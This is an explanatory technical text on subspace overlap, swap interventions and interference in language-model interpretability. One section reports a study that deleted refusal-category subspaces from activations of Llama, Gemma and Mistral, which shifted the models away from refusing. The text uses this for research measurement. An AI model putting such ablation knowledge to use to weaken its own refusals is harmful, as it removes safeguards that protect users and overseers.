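The chance level rises with the size of the larger subspace. The 256-dimensional subspaces that Pîslar and colleagues fitted in GPT-2 small take up a third of its 768 dimensions. Two random subspaces of that size have a mean squared cosine of 0.33, which would be far above the chance level for two planes. Two subspaces whose dimensions add up to more than d must share some directions, whatever they encode.

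Extra dimensions can also hide a shared direction. Suppose two variables use exactly the same direction, but the researcher fits eight dimensions to each and the other seven are unrelated. The mean squared cosine drops from 1 to about 0.13, while the largest cosine stays at 1. This can easily happen with DAS, because a subspace with more dimensions than the variable needs may still score well on swaps.

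If a plane lies inside a 16-dimensional subspace, both of its principal angles are zero. The mean cosine and the mean squared cosine are therefore 1, as they would be for two identical subspaces. *Transformers learn factored representations* also divides by the smaller dimension, so a score of 1 there can mean either that the subspaces are identical or that one contains the other. Dividing the sum by 16 instead would give 0.125. Neither number alone shows that the larger subspace contains the smaller one and has fourteen more dimensions.

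Uneven variance is harder to correct for. The mn/d formula assumes all directions are equally likely, but language model activations vary far more along some directions than others. *Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) measured this with principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Thirty components accounted for 40–90% of the variability in residual streams with roughly 5,000 dimensions.

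Methods that look for large differences between activations will often choose directions from this small set. Suppose two fits independently pick 16 dimensions at random from the same 100. Their expected mean squared cosine is 16/100 = 0.16, about forty times the usual chance level. If they picked from the same 30 dimensions instead, the expected value would be 0.53, and the two subspaces would share at least two dimensions.

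Some studies therefore use stricter baselines. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares attention heads with random matrices weighted by the data, and finds that the subspaces some heads write to are at most slightly more similar than this baseline. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies how language models represent different languages, compares its language subspaces with both random directions and high-variance directions found without language labels.

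Another option is to measure the overlap for a control, such as a variable that should not matter. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fitted four-dimensional subspaces for a persona in different domains, in a model with 5,120 dimensions. They overlapped about 657 times as much as random subspaces would. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, so the paper treats the raw overlap as inconclusive. *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking* trained small networks on modular arithmetic. Some of the networks grokked, meaning that they generalised suddenly, long after fitting their training data. Mean cosines between what attention writes and what the MLP reads were equally high in the networks that never grokked, at 0.84 to 0.95, so this alignment can't explain why only some networks did.

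### Months, weekdays and hours in Llama

Besides the month questions, Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays and the 24-hour clock, and plain sums of two numbers up to 100. For each task, they trained DAS separately for the starting point, the offset (the number to add) and the result, to find a subspace for each. They trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts and tested on 512, all built from questions that the model answers correctly.

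These are the test results for the two inputs just before the MLP block of layer 18:

| Task | Starting point: dimensions | Starting point: IIA | Offset: dimensions | Offset: IIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 8 | 93.4% | 8 | 97.5% |
| Weekdays | 8 | 98.7% | 8 | 98.5% |
| Hours | 16 | 94.0% | 14 | 95.6% |
| Addition | 16 | 61.7% | 15 | 63.8% |

Feucht and colleagues summarise the first three tasks as having an IIA above 95%, although two of the six scores are slightly lower.

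These scores already test whether a swap leaves the other variable alone, because the correct answer depends on both. In the earlier example, the base question asks for two months after April and the source question for six months after October. Moving only the starting month gives December, moving only the offset gives October, moving both gives April, and moving neither gives June. Only December counts as a success for the starting month, so a score of 93.4% means that the swap almost always left the base offset unchanged. Moving the wrong variable could produce the right answer in the hierarchical equality task, but in the month test this happens only when the starting months and the offsets differ by the same amount, give or take a multiple of twelve. For example, with "two months after April" as the base and "three months after May" as the source, either swap gives July. Moving both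 variables gives the right answer only when the offsets are equal or differ by a multiple of twelve. If months and offsets were evenly spread, each of these coincidences would occur in about one pair in twelve.

Swapping the entire activation could not have isolated both variables. At layer 15, swapping the whole last-token vector transferred the weekday offset and left the starting day unchanged 81% of the time, because the starting day had not yet reached that token. Once it had, the token held both variables, so no whole-vector swap there could transfer the starting day alone.

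The two numbers in a plain sum were much harder to separate. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model has partly combined them before layer 18. The size of the subspaces may also have contributed, since the best subspace for the first number had 16 dimensions, the most they tried.

In an appendix, they report overlaps as mean cosines, with 1,000 pairs of random 16-dimensional subspaces as the baseline. According to the main text, the comparison is between subspaces for the same variable in different tasks, such as the starting month and the starting weekday, though the plot's caption could suggest that the starting point overlaps with the offset. Just before the layer 18 MLP, the subspaces for the starting point and for the offset each overlap across tasks well above the baseline. The overlap between subspaces for the result also rises, around layers 16 to 20.

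They attribute this to Llama using one addition mechanism for all four tasks. It converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February. Swaps between tasks support this explanation. In one direction, they copied the result of a sum such as 6 + 8 into a question about months, within the combined span of the two tasks' subspaces. When they did this at layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer about as often as it normally answers month questions correctly. Copying from a month question into a sum made the model output the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time.

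These swaps are better evidence for a shared mechanism than the overlap is. DAS began each fit inside the span of the principal components that explain at least 90% of the variance in the training data. If those spans are similar across tasks, the subspaces already overlapped more than random ones in 4,096 dimensions would when fitting began.

The mean cosines therefore don't establish how the starting point and the offset are oriented relative to each other within a task. The neurons that do the addition provide some evidence. Feucht and colleagues selected 28 MLP neurons whose output directions had a cosine above 0.4 with the subspace for the result of a sum, compared with about 0.06 for a random direction. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on sums from 95% to 24%.

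Each of these neurons reads the activation along two directions, called gate and up, and multiplies the results. In one neuron, the gate direction lies much closer to the starting-point subspace, and the up direction lies closer to the offset subspace. This holds for months, weekdays and hours. If one subspace contained the other, the larger one would be at least as close to both directions, so neither contains the other. They may still share some directions, as long as these do little harm to the swaps on the tested prompts.

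### Subspaces for different kinds of refusal

In *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions*, Sharma, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues (2026) measured overlap between the kinds of request that a chat model refuses. They used ChatGPT and Gemini to generate 100 requests for each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual, deceptive or malicious, and against policy. For each request, they took the difference between the last-token activation with an instruction to comply and the last-token activation with an instruction to follow safety policies strictly.

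A general signal for "refuse" could make all the categories look alike, so Sharma and colleagues first removed the two directions most closely related to the model's decision. They then used the top two principal components of what remained in each category as its subspace. The table gives mean squared cosines, and those between categories are averages over the last twelve layers. For the last column, they resampled the prompts, repeated the fit, and measured how closely the subspaces for the same category matched across fits, eight layers from the end.

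| Model | Different categories | Random subspaces | Same category, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.667 | 0.0005 | 0.686 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.266 | 0.0006 | 0.402 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.332 | 0.0005 | 0.331 |

The random values match the formula, which gives 2/d for two planes. The overlap between categories is far larger. Sharma and colleagues also describe the subspaces as stable, because the refitted ones overlap hundreds of times more than chance. But in Llama and Mistral, a category's subspace resembles its own refit about as much as it resembles another category's subspace. This comparison is rough because the two columns come from different layers, but the fits in those two models hardly seem to distinguish one category from another. Some of the shared structure may also come from the model's response to the instructions, since all five categories used the same pair.

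They then deleted one category's subspace from the activations and measured the change in the log-probability of refusing minus that of complying. In Llama, this difference changed by 4.06 on average for the category itself and by 3.71 for the other categories. The figures were 5.03 and 4.73 in Gemma, and 3.11 and 2.99 in Mistral. Deleting random planes changed the difference by at most 0.025. Adding a third dimension in Gemma made the deletion less selective at the layer they tested. The effect on the category itself hardly changed, from 4.3 to 4.2, while the effect on the others rose from 3.8 to 5.1.

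Overlap only weakly predicted the size of these side effects, with rank correlations of 0.46 in Llama, 0.31 in Mistral and 0.16 in Gemma. This may be partly because the deleted subspaces were fitted before the decision directions were removed, so deleting them could affect refusal in general. The effects were also often one-sided. In Gemma, deleting the subspace for deceptive requests strongly affected refusals of sexual and harmful requests, but deleting the subspaces for those requests had little effect on refusals of deceptive ones. Overlap scores cannot predict this asymmetry because they are the same in both directions. Sharma and colleagues found that the angle between a category's subspace and the decision directions helped explain it, though less so in Mistral.

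### Orthogonal subspaces with correlated contents

Two subspaces can be at right angles and still hold closely related values. Suppose a network writes the same number a along two perpendicular axes, so that h = a · (1, 0) + a · (0, 1). The axes have zero overlap, yet either coordinate determines the other exactly.

In general, if Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the covariance between the coordinates in A and those in B is

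Cov(Aᵀh, Bᵀh) = AᵀΣB

If activations varied equally in all directions, Σ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and projections of the activations onto orthogonal subspaces would be uncorrelated. With uneven variance, AᵀΣB can be large even when AᵀB is zero.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) found this pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the correct answer to a multiple-choice question and the other to predict the answer the model would choose. Adding the same vector to every option's weights doesn't change which option a probe predicts, so they subtracted the average weight vector from each option's weights. For questions with four options, this leaves a subspace of at most three dimensions for each probe.

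They compared the subspaces using the mean principal angle and a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X and Y contain the coordinates of many activations in the two subspaces, with the averages subtracted, then

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1, and for one-dimensional subspaces it is simply the squared correlation. In the example with two copies of a, the angle is 90° and CKA is 1.

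In the middle layers, the mean angle between the probes' subspaces was between 60° and 80°. In the later layers it rose to nearly 90°, close to the 88.7° that Park and colleagues obtained for random subspaces. Even an angle of 80° indicates much more overlap than chance, since its cosine is 0.17, more than seven times the cosine of 88.7°. In the later layers, CKA was still between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces.

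Park and colleagues attribute the high CKA to uneven variance in the residual stream. The two variables are also correlated in the data, because a model often chooses the answer that the knowledge probe identifies as correct. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Llama's answer matched the probe's on 62% of four-option questions. Storing two correlated variables along perpendicular directions would itself make the variance uneven, so uneven variance and correlation are compatible explanations.

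Across eight benchmarks, the knowledge probe and the model's answer also disagreed more often when the angle between the subspaces was larger. The rank correlation was 0.98 for Llama and 0.62 for Qwen, though with only eight benchmarks the result for Qwen could be due to chance. CKA depends on the test questions as well as on the subspaces, so it would probably be lower for a set of questions in which the model's choice was unrelated to the correct answer, even if the subspaces, and therefore the angles, stayed the same.

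## What shared directions do to a swap

Angles and correlations describe two subspaces before an intervention, but an experimenter editing one variable also needs to know how the edit affects the other. This effect can be calculated exactly in a simple case with two variables and two directions.

### A swap along a slanted direction

Suppose that a layer stores two variables, a and b, each equal to +1 or −1, as

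h = a · u + b · v

Here u and v are unit vectors with u·v = 0.5, so they are 60° apart. In two dimensions, they could be u = (1, 0) and v = (0.5, 0.87).

In the base input, a = −1 and b = +1. In the source, a = +1 and b = −1. To give a its source value and leave b alone, an experimenter swaps along u:

1. The source activation minus the base activation is 2u − 2v.
2. The component of this difference along u is 2 − 2 · 0.5 = 1.
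3. Adding 1 · u to the base gives h′ = −u + v + u = v.

The new activation has b = +1, as intended, but a = 0, a value that neither input has. The inputs also differ in b, and that difference has a component along u, so the swap copied some of it along with a. In general, the swap produces

a′ = a_source + (u·v)(b_source − b_base)

The last bracket is −2, 0 or 2, so a′ is off by at most 2(u·v). If u·v is below 0.5, the error is smaller than 1 and a′ keeps the sign of a_source. A later layer that uses only the signs of a and b then computes the right answer for all sixteen pairs of base and source. IIA is 1.00 whether the directions are 61° or 90° apart, so a perfect score does not prove that they are orthogonal. Just below 60°, four of the sixteen pairs fail and IIA drops to 0.75.

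The threshold is the same if the later layer computes the signs of a and b from the dot products u·h and v·h. The sign of a is then always right after the swap, because h′ has the source's component along u. But the swap also changes the component along v, which can reverse the sign of b once u·v exceeds 0.5.

The directions must be closer to orthogonal when the variables have more values. If a and b each took twelve evenly spaced values from −1 to +1, a smaller error would be enough to turn one value into its neighbour. By the same arithmetic, u·v would have to be below 0.045, which means an angle of more than 87° between u and v.

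A DAS search need not return u, either. Swapping along the direction at right angles to v sets a to exactly the right value but moves b from +1 to 0. A direction between u and this one splits the error between a and b. In the example, swapping along a direction tilted 15° from u, away from v, leaves both a and b at 0.58, so both signs are correct. The signs are also correct for every other pair of inputs. By symmetry, a direction tilted 15° from v, away from u, works for swapping b.

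These two tilted directions are 15 + 60 + 15 = 90° apart. So even if a network stores its two variables in directions 60° apart, two separate fits could return perpendicular directions, and a joint fit could reach an IIA of 1.00. This compromise works for any angle above 45°.

### An oblique swap

The ordinary swap fails because it uses u both to measure a and to change it. Changing a does require adding a multiple of u, but measuring it requires a direction w that ignores b. This means that w·u = 1 and w·v = 0, which gives

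w = (u − 0.5v) / 0.75

The swap becomes h′ = h_base + u (w·(h_source − h_base)). In the example, w·(2u − 2v) = 2, so h′ = −u + v + 2u = u + v. Both variables now have the intended value of +1.

The matrix uwᵀ is an oblique projection. Like an orthogonal projection, it has the same effect whether it is applied once or twice. But it discards whatever lies along v, while the orthogonal projection onto u discards whatever is at right angles to u. For two subspaces with orthonormal bases U and V, the oblique projection that keeps the first and ignores the second is

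P = U(UᵀNU)⁻¹UᵀN, where N = I − VVᵀ

An ordinary swap along u requires only u, but an oblique swap also requires v and the directions of any other variables it should ignore. An oblique swap also magnifies small errors in the activation, or in the estimate of v, by the length of w, which is 1/√(1 − (u·v)²). This is 1.15 in the example, but 3.2 when u·v is 0.95 and 7.1 when it is 0.99.

Here, the vector that measures a and the vector that changes it are 30° apart, so a linear probe can recover a perfectly and still be a poor direction for editing it.

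### Slanted and shared directions

When u·v reaches 1, the formula for w divides by zero. The activation is then (a + b) · u, which is zero for both the base and the source in the example. The two inputs are therefore indistinguishable at this layer, and a swap has no difference to copy.

For larger subspaces, the principal angles determine which swaps are possible:

| Relation between the subspaces | Principal angles | Ordinary swap | Oblique swap |
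|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | All 90° | Exact | Same as the ordinary swap |
| Independent but slanted | None 0°, at least one below 90° | Mixes the variables | Exact |
| Shared directions | At least one 0° | Mixes the variables | Undefined |

Subspaces that share a direction can have the same average overlap score as subspaces that are slanted toward each other without sharing a direction, so the score does not show whether an oblique swap is possible.

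Sometimes variables have to share a direction. When GPT-2 small adds three numbers, for example, any edit that changes X while holding Y and Z fixed must also change the total X + Y + Z. A shared direction is a bigger problem for two variables that can vary independently, because later layers need information from elsewhere to separate their contributions along it.

### The order of two swaps

Now suppose that the experimenter wants to set both variables, taking a from one source and b from another. Let P and Q be the orthogonal projections onto the two subspaces, and let s and t be the source activations for a and b. The results are:

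- a first: (I − Q)(I − P)h + (I − Q)Ps + Qt
- b first: (I − P)(I − Q)h + Ps + (I − P)Qt

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

QP(h − s) − PQ(h − t)

If the subspaces are orthogonal, QP and PQ are both zero, so the order makes no difference. The converse also holds. If the two orders give the same result for every base and every pair of sources, they do so when t = h. Then QP(h − s) = 0 for every h − s, so QP is zero and the subspaces are orthogonal.

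In the 60° example, the experimenter takes a from the source (+1, −1) as before and b from a second source, (−1, −1). The intended result is a = +1, b = −1. Swapping b first changes the base to −u − v, and swapping a then gives u − v, which is correct. Swapping a first changes the base to v, and swapping b then gives −1.5v, so a is 0 and b is −1.5.

This result holds only if the two swaps can use different sources. When two planes share one axis and are otherwise perpendicular, their projections commute (PQ = QP), so the order of the swaps does not matter if both use the same source. With different sources, the order matters because the later swap sets the value along the shared axis. Oblique swaps along u and v give the same result in either order, because each does not change the other variable's coefficient.

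### Interference and the square root of overlap

The unwanted change that an edit in one subspace causes in another is called interference. Das and Jena (2026), in *DSCA*, give an upper limit for it. Their method makes a long series of edits to a model that processes images and text. It groups activations into concepts, gives each concept its own subspace, and tries to keep the subspaces nearly orthogonal. For every subspace, they show that

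interference from all other edits ≤ Γ√ε

The bound requires three things:

- Each edit lies entirely within its own concept's subspace.
- The lengths of all the edits applied to one activation add up to at most Γ.
- The sum of squared cosines between any two subspaces is at most ε.

If the columns of Rᵢ and Rⱼ are orthonormal bases for subspaces i and j, an edit with coordinates x in subspace j has coordinates RᵢᵀRⱼx in subspace i. A matrix can't stretch a vector by more than the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries, which is at most √ε for RᵢᵀRⱼ. Adding up the edits proves the bound.

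In the 60° example, ε is 0.25 and √ε is 0.5. Adding 2v to the activation moves its component along u by 1, which equals the bound. Because of the square root, even an overlap of 0.01 can pass on a tenth of an edit, and halving the interference requires reducing the overlap to a quarter of its value.

For larger subspaces, the bound can be very loose. If all sixteen principal cosines between two subspaces are 0.1, then ε is 0.16 and the bound allows up to 40% of an edit to leak. No edit can leak more than 10%, because the fraction that leaks is at most the largest cosine.

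Das and Jena's system does not quite meet the first condition. After computing an edit within a subspace, it multiplies each of the edit's coordinates in the full activation space by a separate factor between 0 and 1, which can move the edit out of the subspace. For example, an edit along (1, 1) becomes an edit along (1, 0) if the second factor is zero. The proof treats these factors as part of the edit's coordinates within the subspace, which is valid only in special cases, such as when all the factors are equal.

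The reported mean overlap is about 0.003 throughout 1,000 edits, and more than 0.1 in a version with nothing to keep the subspaces orthogonal. Both figures are surprisingly low for 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space, since the squared cosines for two random ones would add up to about 4. The reported values may have been normalised, in which case the ε in the bound would be larger.

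In a separate comparison, removing the orthogonality step reduced the success rate of edits from 98.0% to 95.8% and raised the loss on unrelated inputs from 0.5 to 2.8 points. This supports the general idea. However, the bound covers only changes in the activation, and a small change in the activation can still alter an output.

### More features than dimensions

An oblique swap can separate any number of variables whose directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. A d-dimensional space can hold at most d such directions. In superposition, a network represents more than d features by using nearly orthogonal directions, so neither kind of swap can separate all the features exactly.

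High-dimensional spaces have room for very many nearly orthogonal directions. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proves that the number of features a layer can store in a linearly readable way can grow exponentially with its number of neurons. The construction uses random directions.

If a network represents 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound implies that the root-mean-square cosine between pairs of feature directions is at least 0.0205. For random directions, it would be 0.0208. The network therefore can't make this average much lower than chance, though it can easily make it higher by giving many features similar directions.

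Superposition works best when few features are active at once. If twenty features of similar strength are active and the cosines between their directions are around 0.02 with random signs, the total disturbance to any one feature is about 9% of its value. With 2,000 active features, it would be about 90%.

### Training with an orthogonality penalty

*Superposition Without Interference* (Miller, Draye and Schölkopf, 2026) tested whether pushing features apart makes edits cleaner. The paper begins with a theorem about an idealised network with n features. Each feature has a direction of length one, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The network estimates each value from the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction, then computes output probabilities from the estimates.

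The theorem compares the output after an edit with the output of a perfect network that knows the true values. Suppose that K features are active at a time, chosen at random, and that their values are independent with mean zero and variance σ². If an edit changes one value by δ, the squared error, averaged over the features, satisfies

average squared error ≤ ½L²(n − 1)μ(Kσ² + δ²)

L is the largest factor by which the output weights can stretch a vector, and μ is the mean squared cosine between different features. Since the left side is a squared error, the error itself grows no faster than the square root of μ, as in Das and Jena's bound.

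The assumption about dot products matters. In the 60° example, a network that estimated a as u·h would get a + 0.5b, so its estimate would mix the variables even without an intervention, while a network that used w would make no error. The bound is also too loose to guarantee much at a realistic size. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, (n − 1)μ is at least 27, while the squared distance between two sets of probabilities is never more than 2.

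For their main experiment, Miller and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google. They took a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features, 20 of them active at a time, and trained it further with a penalty on squared dot products between feature directions. To save computation, they applied the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen features at each step. They then inserted the autoencoder after layer 13 of 26, so that all information had to pass through it. Finally, they froze the feature directions and fine-tuned the language model on mathematics problems.

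The researchers found 12 features that each stood for a man's first name, such as Mike, and chose 30 word problems about a man. Whenever the feature for the name in the problem became active, they turned it off and turned on the feature for another name. They tested every pair of names in both directions on every problem, for a total of 3,960 tests.

The new name appeared in 62.2% of the model's solutions without a penalty and in 74.9% with the strictest penalty. The old name disappeared almost completely in every version, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

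The second and third columns below show how much else the edit changed. The second gives the share of the original solution's tokens that reappeared in the same order after the edit, so higher is better. The third compares which features were active before and after, and lower is better.

| Penalty weight | Wording kept | Change in active features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 0.000001 | 0.746 | 0.254 |
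| 0.00001 | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 0.0001 | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty gave slightly better results on both measures than any other setting, but the two milder penalties did worse than no penalty. Measured overlap fell with every increase in the penalty, so less overlap did not always mean less interference. In a test with places instead of names, the strictest penalty reduced the change in active features from 0.236 to 0.182 but left the wording measure about the same.

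In a smaller model, Llama 3.2 1B, the new name also appeared more often as the penalty increased. The old name sometimes remained after the edit, but the two strictest penalties removed it more reliably.

The main drawback was that the autoencoder in Gemma used only about two thirds as many features with the strictest penalty as it did without one. Some of the improvement may therefore come from having fewer features to interfere with. The tests were also fairly easy in one respect, since a person's name doesn't affect the answer to an arithmetic problem. Because Miller and colleagues retrained the model around the new directions, the results are weak evidence of how much interference there is in a model without that training.

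### Which inner product counts

All the angles so far depend on the ordinary dot product, which treats the layer's coordinates as a fixed set of perpendicular axes. But we can often change those coordinates without changing the network's behavior. If the next layer computes Wh, replacing h with Ah and W with WA⁻¹ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible matrix A.

In the 60° example, A can be the matrix that sends u to (1, 0) and v to (0, 1). This makes the two directions perpendicular, so an ordinary swap along the first axis changes a and leaves b alone. In the old coordinates, this swap uses the matrix A⁻¹ · diag(1, 0) · A, which is the oblique projection uwᵀ. The original and transformed networks compute the same function, but the ordinary swap works perfectly in the transformed network and leaves a at 0 in the original.

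An inner product defines lengths and angles. It can be written as xᵀMy, where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length. The ordinary dot product has M = I. If a change of coordinates maps x to Ax, then using M = AᵀA in the old coordinates gives the same angles as the dot product in the new ones. An oblique projection is therefore an orthogonal projection under a different inner product.

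*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) lists which quantities stay the same under which changes of coordinates. Rotations, shifts and uniform rescaling preserve the principal angles between two subspaces, but other invertible changes can alter them. All of these changes preserve the number of dimensions the subspaces share. Whether two subspaces share directions therefore depends less on the choice of coordinates than whether they are orthogonal.

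Some parts of the network allow more freedom than others. An attention head compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. Multiplying all the queries by an invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose changes none of these dot products, so the angles between one head's keys can change without changing what the model computes. The position encoding in many current models restricts this freedom but does not remove it.

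This particular change does not affect the residual stream. Most transformers also rescale the stream according to its length before each block, and a general invertible matrix would change that length. Rotations preserve both length and angles, so comparing angles is better justified in the residual stream.

Yao and colleagues accept that training produces a single set of weights, and that the angles in that network are real even if other networks could compute the same function. But they argue that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must first show that the angles are stable across training runs.

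### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, looked for an inner product that reflects meaning. They studied the last step of a language model, where the context x has a vector λ(x), each possible next word y has a vector γ(y), and

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, leaves all these probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it does not favor one set of coordinates over another. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this freedom to choose coordinates to put context and word vectors into one shared space.

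Park, Choe and Veitch chose an inner product using pairs of concepts that can vary freely, which they call causally separable. Gender and language are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, since a word can't undergo both changes at once. They define a causal inner product as one that makes the word directions of any two causally separable concepts orthogonal.

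Finding such an inner product from the definition would require the directions of a great many concepts. They avoid this with an assumption about vocabulary: if someone picks a word at random from the model's list, knowing its value for one concept says nothing about its value for a separable one. They also assume that a causal inner product exists and that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. These assumptions narrow the choice but still leave d free parameters. The simplest setting of those parameters gives

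⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ y

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. Using this inner product is the same as whitening, which means stretching and squeezing the space until the word vectors vary equally in every direction.

The method also gives an edit direction for each concept W, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, where γ_W is the word direction for W. Adding this to the context vector should change W and leave separable concepts unchanged, because its dot product with their word directions is zero. The oblique swap uses the same idea, but with an explicit list of directions to avoid instead of the covariance matrix. In LLaMA-2 7B, adding the male-to-female edit raised the odds of "queen" over "king" but left the odds of "King" over "king" almost unchanged.

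They computed the causal inner products between 27 concepts, including verb endings, capital letters and pairs of languages. Most were close to zero, with exceptions mainly among related concepts. The ordinary dot product also worked fairly well in LLaMA-2, although the direction from frequent to infrequent words had high cosines with many concepts it should have been separate from. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary dot product did not capture the relations between concepts, but the causal inner product still did. Concepts in the same network can therefore appear orthogonal or overlapping, depending on the inner product used.

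But whitening may produce right angles too easily. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied the method from a follow-up paper to concepts that should not look orthogonal. Joy and sadness came out nearly perpendicular, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of random words also came out nearly perpendicular, as did concepts in a model whose word vectors were random numbers.

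This is partly because random vectors in 2,048 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2B's residual stream, typically have cosines of only about 0.02. If there were at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors exactly orthogonal, and the directions for any invented categories would then be orthogonal too.

Orthogonality after whitening is weak evidence of what a model has learned. This matters less for the editing results, which Park, Choe and Veitch tested through the model's outputs. Related concepts in their experiment also had inner products clearly above zero, so whitening had not erased all the structure. But they studied only the final step of the model, and their formula has no direct counterpart for the middle layers, where researchers usually look for variables with DAS.

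### Why training produces near-right angles

If the training objective does not favor the ordinary dot product, it is odd that the dot product works as well as it does in LLaMA-2. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran et al., 2024) offers an explanation based on a simplified model of language in which every word corresponds to a unique combination of yes-or-no concepts. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves the others open, and a graph records which concepts depend on each other.

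Consider two words that differ only in concept i, with vectors g₁ and g₀. In a context with vector f, the log odds of the first word over the second are (g₁ − g₀)·f. Now take a context that leaves concept i open, and a second one that also reveals the value of concept j. If the two concepts are unrelated, this extra information doesn't change the odds for i. A network that has learned the right probabilities must therefore satisfy

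(g₁ − g₀)·(f_with j − f_without j) = 0

The word direction for concept i is orthogonal to the context direction for concept j. This holds in any coordinates, because a change to the word vectors comes with a compensating change to the context vectors. It makes the two word directions orthogonal to each other only if each concept's word direction also coincides with its context direction.

Jiang and colleagues argue that when training requires a large dot product between two vectors, gradient descent tends to make them point the same way over many steps, because each step moves each vector towards the other. The result therefore depends on the coordinates in which gradient descent is run, even though the objective does not depend on them.

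The proof covers a much simpler problem than real training. It uses an exponential loss and contexts that reveal only one concept, and it assumes that the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. Random vectors in many dimensions nearly meet this last condition.

In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between a concept's word direction and its context direction was 0.97 to 0.99. The alignment was much weaker in LLaMA-2, in a comparison of sentences in different languages with the corresponding pairs of words, although matching directions were still more similar than most mismatched ones. The paper acknowledges that real language can violate its assumptions, for example because a word may not correspond to a unique combination of concepts.

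The simulations also produced nearly orthogonal directions for concepts that were connected in the graph. Jiang and colleagues suggest this happens because the vectors become very long while the dot products between different concepts stay moderate, which pushes the cosines towards zero. If the same thing happens in language models, two concepts can have nearly orthogonal directions even though they depend on each other in the training data.

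## Measuring interference in the network's behaviour

In Sharma and colleagues' refusal experiments, the overlap between two subspaces only weakly predicted how much deleting one affected the other. A more direct way to measure interference is to edit one variable and then ask the model about the others. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for this, which several later studies have used.

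### Cause and Iso

RAVEL covers five kinds of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each has four to six attributes. A city's attributes, for example, are its country, continent, language, timezone, latitude and longitude. Every question is about one attribute of one entity, and the swap takes place at the last token of the entity's name.

Suppose a researcher has fitted a subspace to "continent". The source is the sentence "Tokyo is a large city", and the base is a question about Paris. After the swap, the model should answer as follows:

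| Question about Paris | Correct answer after the swap | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Which continent is it in? | Asia | Cause |
| Which language do people speak there? | French | Iso |
| Which country is it in? | France | Iso |

Write A(E) for the true value of attribute A for entity E, and swap the subspace for A from a source entity E′ into a base entity E. The scores are

Cause(A) = share of questions about A that the model answers with A(E′)

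Iso(A) = average, over every other attribute B, of the share of questions about B that the model answers with B(E)

Disentangle(A) = ½ (Cause(A) + Iso(A))

The month questions given to Llama needed only one score, because the correct answer depended on both the starting month and the offset. RAVEL needs two because each question depends on only one attribute. Copying everything about Tokyo into the network's representation of Paris would give a perfect Cause score, and the unwanted changes to other attributes would show up only in the answers to questions about them.

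An edit that does nothing has a Cause score near 0 and an Iso score near 1, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. An edit that replaces the city completely also scores about 50%. Many results are close to this level. On entities outside the training data, four of the eight methods Huang and colleagues compared scored below 50%, including sparse autoencoders at 48.6%.

Because Iso is an average, it can also hide a serious side effect on one attribute. If an edit never changes four attributes but changes the fifth in half of cases, Iso is still 90%.

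### Adding a penalty for side effects

In this comparison, DAS trained only on questions about the target attribute, so nothing discouraged it from changing the others. Huang and colleagues therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which adds the other questions to the loss:

loss(A) = CE(answer to a question about A, A(E′)) + average over B ≠ A of CE(answer to a question about B, B(E))

The first term rewards a successful transfer, and the second penalises any change to another attribute. The researchers still fit a separate linear subspace for each attribute.

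They tested both methods on Llama2-7B, Meta's 2023 language model. One test used new entities with familiar question templates, and the other used familiar entities with new templates. The Cause and Iso columns below average the results over the five kinds of entity.

| Test | Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New entities | DAS | 47.7 | 65.2 | 56.5 |
| New entities | Multi-task DAS | 32.5 | 87.8 | 60.1 |
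| New templates | DAS | 63.5 | 51.1 | 57.3 |
| New templates | Multi-task DAS | 48.2 | 83.0 | 65.6 |

Multi-task DAS had the highest Disentangle score in both tests. But the whole improvement came from Iso, while Cause fell by about 15 points, so the penalty reduced the edits' side effects partly by making the edits less effective.

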